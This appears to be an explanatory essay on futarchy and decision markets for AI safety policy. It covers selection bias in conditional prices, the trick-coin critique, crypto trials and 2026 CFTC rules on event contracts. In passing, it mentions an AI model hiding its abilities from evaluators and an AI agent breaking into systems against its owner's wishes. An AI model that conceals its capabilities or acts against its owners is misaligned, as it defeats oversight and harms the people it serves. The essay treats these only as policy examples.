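Under Hanson's futarchy, a government would go further and use conditional contracts to choose its policies. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007) sets out the procedure.

1. Voters elect representatives, as they do now. The representatives no longer choose policies. They define a numerical measure of national welfare, which Hanson calls GDP+, and oversee the agencies that calculate it.
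2. Somebody proposes a policy, perhaps for a fee.
3. Two markets open in assets that will pay in proportion to the welfare measure some years later. Trades in one count only if the policy becomes law, and trades in the other count only if it doesn't.
4. If the prices clearly show higher expected welfare with the policy, it becomes law.
5. The market whose condition failed refunds its traders. The other stays in force until the agencies publish the measure, and then pays out.

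Suppose the measure is an index from 0 to 100 and each asset pays one cent per point in 2036. A bill would require safety tests before an AI model's release. The asset tied to passing the bill trades at 63 cents, and the asset tied to rejecting it trades at 61 cents. If the rules treat two cents as a clear difference, the bill becomes law, and people who paid 61 cents for the rejection asset get their money back.

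*Futarchy*, Hanson's short statement of the idea, argues that democracies often adopt policies that hurt nearly everyone, although somebody knew beforehand that the policies were bad. Betting markets would pay those people to speak up and charge the ill-informed for their mistakes. As evidence, Hanson cites comparisons in which betting markets came closer than major national polls to US presidential results 451 times out of 596, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales 6 times out of 8. These comparisons test whether a market can predict an event that other people decide, but not whether it can choose well between policies, which requires traders to estimate the results of policies that may never be adopted.

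### When pausing looks dangerous

The main technical objection is that decision-makers often know something traders don't, so a conditional price reflects the reasons for a decision as well as its effect. Suppose a new AI model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Officials have confidential test results, and they pause 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. A pause halves the risk of an incident in both cases. Traders know all these figures, but not which kind of model this is.

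| | Risk if the model is dangerous | Risk if it is safe | Average over all models | Conditional price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a pause | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 8.2 cents |
| Without a pause | 20% | 2% | 11% | 5.6 cents |

Four out of five paused models are dangerous, so a contract that counts only if there is a pause is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 cents. Four out of five models that are not paused are safe, so a contract that counts only if there is no pause is worth 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.6 cents. Both prices are correct forecasts, but an official who took them as advice would conclude that pausing a model makes an accident about 50% more likely, when pausing halves the risk.

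Prices in a conditional market on pauses become more misleading as officials get better at judging which models to pause. If their test results were worthless and they paused models at random, the contracts would trade at 5.5 and 11 cents, and comparing them would correctly show the effect of a pause. As officials become more accurate, the gap between the prices shrinks, and once they sort models correctly more than about 70% of the time, pausing starts to look harmful.

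Hanson has discussed this problem, which he calls decision selection bias, since 1999. Others have found it independently, including Anders_H, whose 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* used a US presidential election to show how a society governed by futarchy could make the wrong choice.

### The trick coin

The critique that drew the most attention, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, compares conditional prices to the statistics in an observational health study. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomized trials suggest that the vitamin does little. Similarly, even if every trader thinks that firing Elon Musk would help Tesla, its shares might trade lower in a market whose trades count only if the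 board fires him, because the firing might be a sign that the company was already in trouble.

Many supporters of futarchy reply that the problem goes away if the price decides, because then officials' hidden reasons play no part. Dynomight answers with an example of two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads on each flip. Coin B lands the same way on every flip, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Each coin has a market, and whichever has the higher price when trading ends gets flipped and pays its holders $1 for heads. Holders of the other coin's contracts get a refund. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader who expects other people to find out which way coin B lands should pay more for B. If it always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay, and if it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

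Bolton Bailey ran this test on Manifold, with a rule that the organizer would reveal the truth about coin B a day before trading ended. Traders soon bid coin B up to about 90%, according to the Manifold newsletter post *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Another user opened extra markets to correct the gap, but the gap persisted.

In the essay's comments, the user So8res objected that nobody should push coin B into the lead without good reason to think it is the better coin. The refund protects a buyer only while other people's information decides which coin gets flipped. Dynomight conceded that someone who knows they are placing the last bid should bid honestly, but worried that everybody would then wait until the last second. In Bailey's test, the price was right when trading ended because by then everyone knew what coin B was.

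Dynomight then proposed a harder version, in which nobody knows when trading will end. Each day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends trading, a 2 reveals whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails, and any other number does nothing. Trading is as likely to end before the reveal as after it. If trading ends first and coin B has the higher price, a buyer of B collects 59 cents on average. If the reveal comes first, the buyer collects $1 for heads and gets a refund for tails. The buyer breaks even at a price of about 74 cents, so coin B stays above coin A's 60 cents until trading ends or the reveal comes.

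Picking a 59% coin over a 60% coin is a trivial mistake, but the same arithmetic can produce much larger ones. If coin B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, it would still trade at about 62 cents and be picked over the 60% coin. In AI, coin B might be an untested containment method that either works or does nothing, with trial results due on an uncertain date. If officials had to choose before the results arrived, a market like this would favor the untested method over one known to work fairly well.

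### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the arithmetic but disputes its importance. He argues that prices go wrong only when the price comes first, then new information, then a decision that uses the information. Officials can avoid that order by deciding just after they read the price. If they don't know when they will want to decide, they can hold a market just before each possible decision date, with "wait" as one of the options. In the coin example, traders would choose on each date between coin A, coin B and waiting for the reveal.

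This answers the coin problem well, but not the problem of the paused models, where the officials already have the information when trading opens. For that case, Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests either letting the price alone decide or letting people who know what the officials know trade in the market.

If a rule paused models based on price alone, and nobody who had seen the test results could trade, the contracts would trade at 5.5 cents with a pause and 11 cents without one. The rule would pause every model, safe or dangerous, because traders couldn't tell them apart. The prices would be unbiased, but the test results would go unused.

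Letting officials and evaluators trade would put their information into the price. But a developer who shares confidential results with a testing institute probably won't accept the institute's staff betting on them. Those staff would also gain or lose money on a decision they influence. As an alternative, Hanson also suggests publishing the results before trading. That would work wherever publication does no harm, but a report explaining how a model got past its safeguards might be too dangerous to publish, and the worst findings are the most likely to be too dangerous.

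Hanson also wants officials to read prices over a short, announced period, so that traders know when to bring new information. But manipulators would also know when to push the price. Traders appear to have exploited the fixed closing moment in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, and a developer that could lose hundreds of millions of dollars from a pause would have a much stronger reason to manipulate the price.

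### Deciding a few cases at random

Medical researchers assign drugs at random to separate a drug's effect from the reasons people take it, and decision markets can use the same method. Hanson suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. Traders would then know that some rejections had nothing to do with hidden information.

In the example of the paused models, officials would cancel one pause in twenty by lot. This alone hardly helps, because the canceled pauses are a small part of all the cases without a pause. The price of the "no pause" contract rises only from 5.6 cents to about 6.1, still below the 8.2 cents with a pause. A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the market shouldn't count only the cases decided at random. It should, at least when officials and not prices make the other decisions. A contract that counts only if officials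 choose a pause and the lottery then cancels it would trade at 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2 = 16.4 cents, which is correctly twice the price of the contract with a pause.

Such a contract would almost never count. Officials pause half the models and cancel 5% of the pauses, so traders get a refund 97.5% of the time. A trader who corrected a price that was 10 cents too low would earn an average of a quarter of a cent per contract. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied scoring rules, the formulas behind automatic market makers such as Hanson's. They showed that no such rule gives each trader a reason to report honestly when officials always take the option the forecasts favor. Later designs give every option some chance of being chosen and scale up the payments on the unlikely ones. A contract that counts one time in 40 would pay 40 times as much, and its traders would have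 to put up 40 times the money. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run a design of this kind through ordinary buying and selling.

Canceling a pause at random also raises an ethical objection, because it exposes the public to a model that officials think is dangerous. In the example, it doubles the risk of an incident from 8.2% to 16.4%. Hanson reasons that randomly skipping a change does less harm than randomly making one, which is sensible for most laws, but for AI safety, randomly adding a pause does less harm than randomly skipping one. Officials could pause 5% of the models they would have cleared. The risk for those models would fall from 5.6% to 2.8%, so this lottery would also show that a pause halves the risk. Developers would object to the delay, perhaps in court, but a short random delay is much easier to defend than a random release.

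### Futarchy in practice

No country has adopted futarchy. Most of its practical use has been in crypto organizations, whose members hold tokens with a market price. In a 2014 post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, Buterin discussed futarchy as a way to run such organizations. The token's price can serve as the measure of welfare, and it is available without waiting years. MetaDAO, an organization on the Solana blockchain, has run itself this way. Traders bet on what its token will be worth if a proposal passes and what it will be worth if the proposal fails. The proposal passes if the first price is far enough above the second.

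This arrangement invites proposals designed to win the comparison without helping anyone. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an analysis on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes ways a proposer can make the token trade higher in the "pass" market than in the "fail" market without creating matching value for its holders. For example, a large holder can announce that they will sell all their tokens if their proposal fails. Traders correctly lower the "fail" price in response, which makes the proposal look good by comparison. The analysis concludes that such systems can't yet run without human reviewers who screen the proposals.

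An AI developer could use the same tactic by announcing that it will move its research abroad if a safety rule passes. Traders who believed the threat would expect the country to do worse under the rule and lower the price accordingly, so futarchy would reject it. Legislators hear such threats too, but they can decide that a company is bluffing or refuse on principle to give in. Futarchy only compares two prices, so a person would have to decide beforehand which threats to exclude.

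In 2025 Optimism, which runs a network built on Ethereum, tried futarchy on a set of grants. Traders using play money forecast how much a grant would increase the value of users' deposits with each project, and the projects with the best forecasts received the grants. That value is easy to check, but it rises with the price of cryptocurrencies whether or not a grant does any good, and a project can raise it for a while by paying people to make deposits. A count of AI incidents would have similar faults, since it could change for reasons unrelated to a policy and could be manipulated.

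Manifold's users have also tried futarchy on a game. A user, Tumbles, played rock paper scissors against the site, choosing each move in secret and locking it in before trading opened. Traders then bet on whether the site would win the match if it played rock, paper or scissors in that round, and the site played the move with the highest price. Tumbles could trade too, except in the last 12 hours of each round. The site won 4–3, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Coin flips would win such a match half the time, so the result is very weak support for futarchy, and the newsletter doesn't treat it as serious evidence. The design is still instructive because the best-informed trader, Tumbles, wanted the market to choose badly. A developer betting on whether to restrict its own model would be in much the same position.

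The newsletter also defends futarchy against the trick coin by comparing the example to gerrymandering. A party with 40% support can win a majority of seats if district boundaries are drawn carefully enough, and people conclude that boundaries need care, not that republics can't work. But law and practice have had centuries to deal with such abuses in elections, while futarchy has had a few years of trials in crypto proposals and with play money. That is a reason to try it first on decisions where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, rather than on whether to release a dangerous model, where a mistake may be serious and irreversible.

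### Who would set the measure for AI?

Under futarchy, defining welfare is the most important political decision, because every policy follows from it. Hanson wants agencies to measure welfare with enough duplication and monitoring to deter corruption, and enough independence that changes elsewhere in government don't sway their figures. The definition should mostly list outcomes that people want, and courts could strike down changes that break this rule.

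A broad measure such as GDP+ would be nearly useless for judging a single AI safety rule. Suppose a rule cuts the chance of a disaster that would wipe out the whole index from 1% to 0.9%. If the index asset trades at about 60 cents, the rule would add 0.06 cents to its price, far less than the usual gap between the buying and selling prices. The price would therefore not reliably show the rule's benefit, even if the rule were well worth having. Traders would undervalue the rule further if they expected money to be worth little after a disaster.

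A narrower measure would register the rule's effect, but its score could improve just because fewer incidents came to light. If the measure were the number of reported AI incidents, a law requiring developers to report more of them would raise the count. Traders would correctly forecast a worse score and the law would fail, while a law that made reporting harder would pass. Overseers could count only incidents confirmed by an independent investigator, but then cutting the budget for investigators would improve the score.

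Any measure also has to fix trade-offs that people now argue about case by case. Representatives would have to say how many months of delay to a useful medical model are worth a one-point cut in the risk of a serious accident, and whether a world with faster growth and a few very powerful companies counts as better. The economist Tyler Cowen has objected that values and beliefs can't be separated so easily. The objection is strong for AI, because people's views on how much safety to trade for progress depend heavily on how dangerous they believe the technology is. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely will probably give it little weight in the formula, and by the time evidence changes their mind, the markets may have decided several years of policy under the old formula.

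Elected representatives are still a better choice to write the formula than developers, who now write most of the thresholds for when a model is too risky to release. But representatives answer to the voters of one country, and Hanson's measure is of national welfare. A pause that cost American developers a billion dollars in sales but prevented an accident in Brazil would lower the American score.

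## Which rules and market designs keep the information and limit the harm?

Governments decide which event contracts an exchange may list and who may trade them, though none lets markets choose its AI policy. On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a rule on contracts about crime, violence and games. It takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so February 2027 at the earliest.

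### How the American rule works

An American exchange usually lists a contract by certifying to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law, without waiting for approval. Under a provision Congress passed in 2010, the CFTC can then block the contract if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or activity unlawful under federal or state law, and the agency finds it contrary to the public interest. The CFTC can add similar activities by rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026).

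Under the new rule, a contract "involves" an activity only if something that happens within the activity determines its settlement. The CFTC's June draft, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), gives examples. A contract on whether Iran starts a war in the Strait of Hormuz involves war, but one on how much crude oil passes through the strait does not, even though a war could cut the flow. A contract on a murder involves an unlawful act, but one on whether a court convicts the fraudster Bernard Madoff by a certain date does not, because a court acts lawfully when it convicts someone.

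If a contract does involve a listed activity, the CFTC then weighs the public interest. It considers whether the contract helps people insure against a loss or discover a price. Against that, it weighs the risks of manipulation, unclear settlement and misuse of confidential information, and whether the exchange can police the trading. The rule bans nothing automatically, but the CFTC expects to block the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. In February 2026, the CFTC withdrew a 2024 proposal that would have banned all five categories outright (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*).

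The CFTC must start any review within 10 days of a contract's listing. It sends the exchange its concerns by day 15 and has until day 90 to issue an order. If it doesn't, the contract stays listed. Exchanges listed more than 8,000 contracts in May 2026, or about 2,600 every ten days, so the agency could easily miss one. The June draft would let it review similar contracts as a group.

Trading can also continue during the review. The CFTC can ask an exchange to suspend a contract, but the June draft acknowledged that no statute obliges the exchange to agree. A contract on whether something terrible will happen this month could open and pay out before the agency decides.

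Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accuses the agency of misapplying the statute and imposing red tape on itself. In 2012 and 2023, the CFTC blocked election contracts by asking whether a contract "considered as a whole" involved a listed activity. A federal court rejected the 2023 order a year later, and the agency dropped its appeal. That ruling supports the CFTC's current reading of "involve" but didn't require the ten-day deadline, so Shaw's complaint about red tape is the stronger of the two.

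### Finding out who is trading

The CFTC approved a second rule on November 23. From January 29, 2027, exchanges must report trading in event contracts under the system used for futures and collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova (2026), *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). The rule covers certain fully collateralized contracts, for which the venue holds the whole payout from the start (Crowdfund Insider (2026), *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*). With this data, investigators could tell much sooner when several accounts belong to one person.

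The law on insider trading has not changed. The CFTC's general rule against fraud prohibits trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its owner. In February 2026, enforcement staff issued an advisory after an exchange closed two cases of trading on nonpublic information, according to Mayer Brown's *The Odds Are In* (2026). The first federal charges followed in the spring.

None of this reaches an anonymous account on an overseas venue, such as the one that won money on the Paris thermometer. The CFTC's June draft treats this gap as a reason against banning a contract if the ban would push its traders to foreign markets with less supervision.

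### Places that call it gambling

State gambling regulators in the United States argue that event contracts are bets and need a state license. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* describes lawsuits over whether these contracts are "swaps", which are derivatives regulated under federal law, and notes that the CFTC has itself sued states. In October 2026 the agency removed licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed adding event contracts to it (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the aim as putting prediction markets outside state control.

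Other countries apply gambling law. Singapore blocked Polymarket in January 2025, and Polymarket had stopped taking bets from France a few weeks earlier, after the French gambling regulator began to examine it. Britain licenses the exchange Betfair as a gambling business. Prices can still be informative under gambling law, since Betfair was one of the two venues whose prices were first to reflect most news about the 2024 American election. Gambling law can also punish insiders. In April 2025, Britain's Gambling Commission charged 15 people with cheating over bets on the date of the 2024 general election.

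A gambling regulator, though, has no duty to consider whether a price informs the public. It looks at the customer's losses, age and honesty. The CFTC has moved some way toward this approach. According to Gayed, on December 3 it proposed limits on undisclosed paid promotion by influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style odds and betting with credit cards.

Some members of Congress want flat bans. In April 2026, eight senators including Jeffrey Merkley asked the CFTC to prohibit all contracts on elections, war, military action, terrorism and sport. A bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in March would bar exchanges from listing contracts on war, terrorism, assassination or a person's death. Unlike the 90-day review, such a ban takes effect before anyone trades. But it would remove the strike contracts that gave readers a fair warning in June 2025, and some of that trading would move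 overseas.

### Four AI contracts under the rule

| Sample contract | What settles it | On the list? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named model comes out by June 30 | The developer's release | No | Allowed |
| An AI-run cyberattack closes a US hospital this year | The attack | Yes, as an unlawful act | Review, then probably a ban |
| An AI incident kills 100 people before 2028 | A count of deaths | Depends on the cause | Doubtful |
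| A named evaluator publishes a finding that a model hid its abilities | The report | No | Allowed, if the exchange deals with manipulation |

A contract on a product's release date is the easy case because launching a product is lawful, so the contract never reaches the public-interest step. Staff who bet on it may still be committing fraud, which prosecutors would handle.

The cyberattack contract would get the strictest treatment. In its June draft, the CFTC called contracts on federal crimes highly likely to fail the test, except those on general crime rates over long periods. It reasoned that anyone who knows about a planned crime should tell the authorities, that publicity could inspire copycats, and that people planning an attack could buy NO to make a target look safe. An exchange could probably still list a contract on the number of ransomware attacks reported nationwide next year.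 Its price would help an official set a budget, but no particular hospital could learn from it that an attack was coming.

An exchange could also reword the contract to pay if a federal agency publishes an advisory blaming an AI system for a hospital closure. Publishing an advisory is lawful, like convicting Madoff, so the reworded contract seems to fall outside the rule, yet it would reward an attacker almost as well. The rule may also not cover attacks that nobody ordered. American computer-crime law mainly punishes people who break in intentionally, so it is unclear whether a break-in by an AI agent acting against its owner's wishes is an "unlawful activity."

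The rule lists assassination but not accidental death. If a faulty AI system in a power grid killed 100 people without any crime, a contract on the death toll would apparently escape review, while a contract on a cyberattack that hurt nobody would not. If an attack caused the deaths, the rule would cover a contract on the toll, because the toll would measure the extent of an unlawful act. A contract that pays in either case could be treated either way. The CFTC could add fatal accidents as a "similar activity", but only by making another rule.

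Contracts on an evaluator's verdict are the most likely to damage oversight, and they get the lightest check. Publishing a report is lawful, so the CFTC would never reach the question of whether a few people hold all the important information. The exchange still has a general duty not to list contracts that are easy to manipulate. In September the agency warned operators that bets on whether a person will say certain words carry heightened manipulation risks, which platforms must address before listing them (Law360, *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*). A bet on whether a report will contain the word "concealment" is similar. The final rule also treats single actions within a game as easier to manipulate than the game's result (Hayes 2026, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*), but that distinction applies only to sport.

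For most contracts on AI evaluations, then, the protection has to come from whoever designs the market.

### Several settlement sources

Requiring more than one record to agree before a contract pays makes tampering harder. Suppose a bettor has a 10% chance of corrupting any single evaluator, by bribery or threats. A contract that settles on one evaluator's verdict then carries the same 10% chance of a false payout. If three evaluators test the model separately and two must agree, the chance falls to 2.8%. If the contract is instead worded to pay when any one of the three reports a problem, the chance rises to 27%.

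This safeguard delays some warnings and misses others. Early warnings often come from a single tester who noticed something the others missed. A two-out-of-three contract wouldn't pay on that finding, and its price would barely move until a second team confirmed the problem. Often no second team exists, since developers choose who sees an unreleased model. The three evaluators also have to work independently. If two of them rely on the developer's test logs, someone who alters the logs corrupts both sets of findings.

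Averaging, which fixed the Bitcoin contract, doesn't work for one-off judgments.

### Paying for the price

A contract on an evaluator's finding would need a sponsor, and Hanson's automatic market maker lets the sponsor know the worst case beforehand. After the program has sold *y* YES and *n* NO contracts, it has taken in

*b* × ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)) − *b* × ln 2

If the event happens, the program owes *y* dollars. The first term is always larger than *y*, because the sum inside the logarithm is e^(*y*/*b*) plus a positive number. So the program can fall short by at most *b* × ln 2, and the same limit applies if the event doesn't happen. With *b* at 1,000, the sponsor of a yes-or-no question can lose at most about $693.

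That limit assumes the market opens at 50 cents. For a rare disaster, the sponsor can open it at 1 cent. With *b* at 1,000, the sponsor then loses up to $4,605 if the disaster happens and at most about $10 if it doesn't. If the disaster's true probability is 1%, the expected loss is at most $56. A foundation could sponsor a hundred such questions for an expected loss of at most $5,600, though it would need reserves in case several disasters happened together.

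To choose *b*, the sponsor has to know what it wants to buy. A trader who finds that the true chance is *q* when the price is *p*, and trades until the price matches, earns on average

*b* × [*q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

Suppose the price is 5 cents and careful research would show a 20% risk. The formula gives an expected profit of 0.14 × *b*. With *b* at 1,000, that is $140, enough to reward somebody for reading a report. If the research takes $14,000 of an expert's time, *b* has to be about 100,000, and the sponsor of a market that opens at 50 cents risks losing $69,300. Regulators routinely pay more than that for a consultant's study, but they get the study whatever it finds. The expert who trades has an 80% chance of losing money, because the trade pays off only if the incident happens, so the sponsor would have to offer more.

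A subsidy of that size would also make sabotage profitable, since the engineer who let the dangerous test continue would gain about $22,500 on average and face an expected punishment of $10,000. The sponsor therefore needs some protection against people who could cause the accident.

### Position limits or names

A position limit caps how many contracts one person may hold. If the limit in this market were 25,000, the engineer's scheme would earn about $4,800 and stop being worthwhile. But the limit would also apply to the honest researcher, who would earn about $3,600 on average from 25,000 contracts, too little to cover $14,000 of work. Those purchases would raise the price only from 5 cents to 6.3 cents. Raising it to 20 cents would take seven such traders, each of whom would have to do the research or trust someone who had.

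Studies of the 2024 elections disagree about how accurate PredictIt was, so they don't settle how much its cap on stakes reduced accuracy. Either way, a limit should count contracts, not dollars. The Paris bettor staked only $119, which any reasonable limit on stakes would have allowed, but held about 21,500 contracts.

Identifying traders could deter the same scheme without restricting the researcher. If the exchange knows who holds each account and shares that with investigators after an incident, the engineer's chance of getting caught might rise from 2% to 10%. The expected punishment would then rise to $50,000, more than twice what the scheme earns, so no limit would be needed. For accidents that only a few people could cause, identifying traders therefore looks like better protection than limits. Limits are still useful against strangers, whom investigators may never connect to the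 event, but they work only where the exchange can tell that 19 accounts belong to one person.

Requiring traders to identify themselves would deter frightened insiders. An engineer might bet under a false name on a danger the company was hiding, but not under a real one. Such a bet would usually breach a duty of confidence, so the law already excludes this information by design, and an identification rule would exclude it more reliably. Names also don't reveal motive, so a developer could still openly hold down the price of a contract on its own incidents and claim that it was simply confident in its safety.

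### Keeping insiders out

An exchange can go further and bar certain people from trading. In its June draft, the CFTC counted such bans, along with customer identification and surveillance, in an exchange's favor when weighing contracts on listed activities.

If evaluators are banned from betting, the public loses almost no information, because they publish what they find. The public learns it at most a few days later than it would from market prices, and the evaluator can truthfully tell a developer that nobody on the team may bet. The public loses more if a developer's staff are banned, because the company may never publish what they know. This is a reason to pair any ban with a protected way to report dangers to a regulator.

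People can evade both bans. On Manifold, one person who had seen the statement on AI risk told two friends, and all three bought. An exchange can match accounts against a staff list, but that check would miss friends. A softer rule that let staff buy only NO on incidents at their own company would be worse than a full ban. Staff would profit from safety, but they would also profit from leaving an incident out of the record.

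### Markets for experts only

Another design admits only vetted traders, such as fifty forecasters, security researchers and engineers whom a regulator invites and funds. Outsiders then couldn't trade to distort the price or profit from an accident. If the regulator kept the price private, a developer also couldn't quote it in a press release, but the public would lose its independent check on the regulator.

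Limiting who can trade does not by itself satisfy the CFTC. In December 2020 the exchange ErisX proposed contracts on American football games, open only to traders with a commercial connection to the sport. The agency opened a review, and ErisX withdrew the contracts one day before the review deadline.

An invitation-only market misses what outsiders know, such as the hospital technician who watches an AI system misbehave or the trader who notices a pattern that specialists dismiss. Experts can also be wrong together, as both groups were in 2022 about AI and the Mathematical Olympiad. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that make them, so a sponsor has to choose between traders with a conflict of interest and traders who know less. Fifty experts could also give their estimates with no money at stake, and a regulator that already knows whom to ask would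 need a reason to run a market instead.
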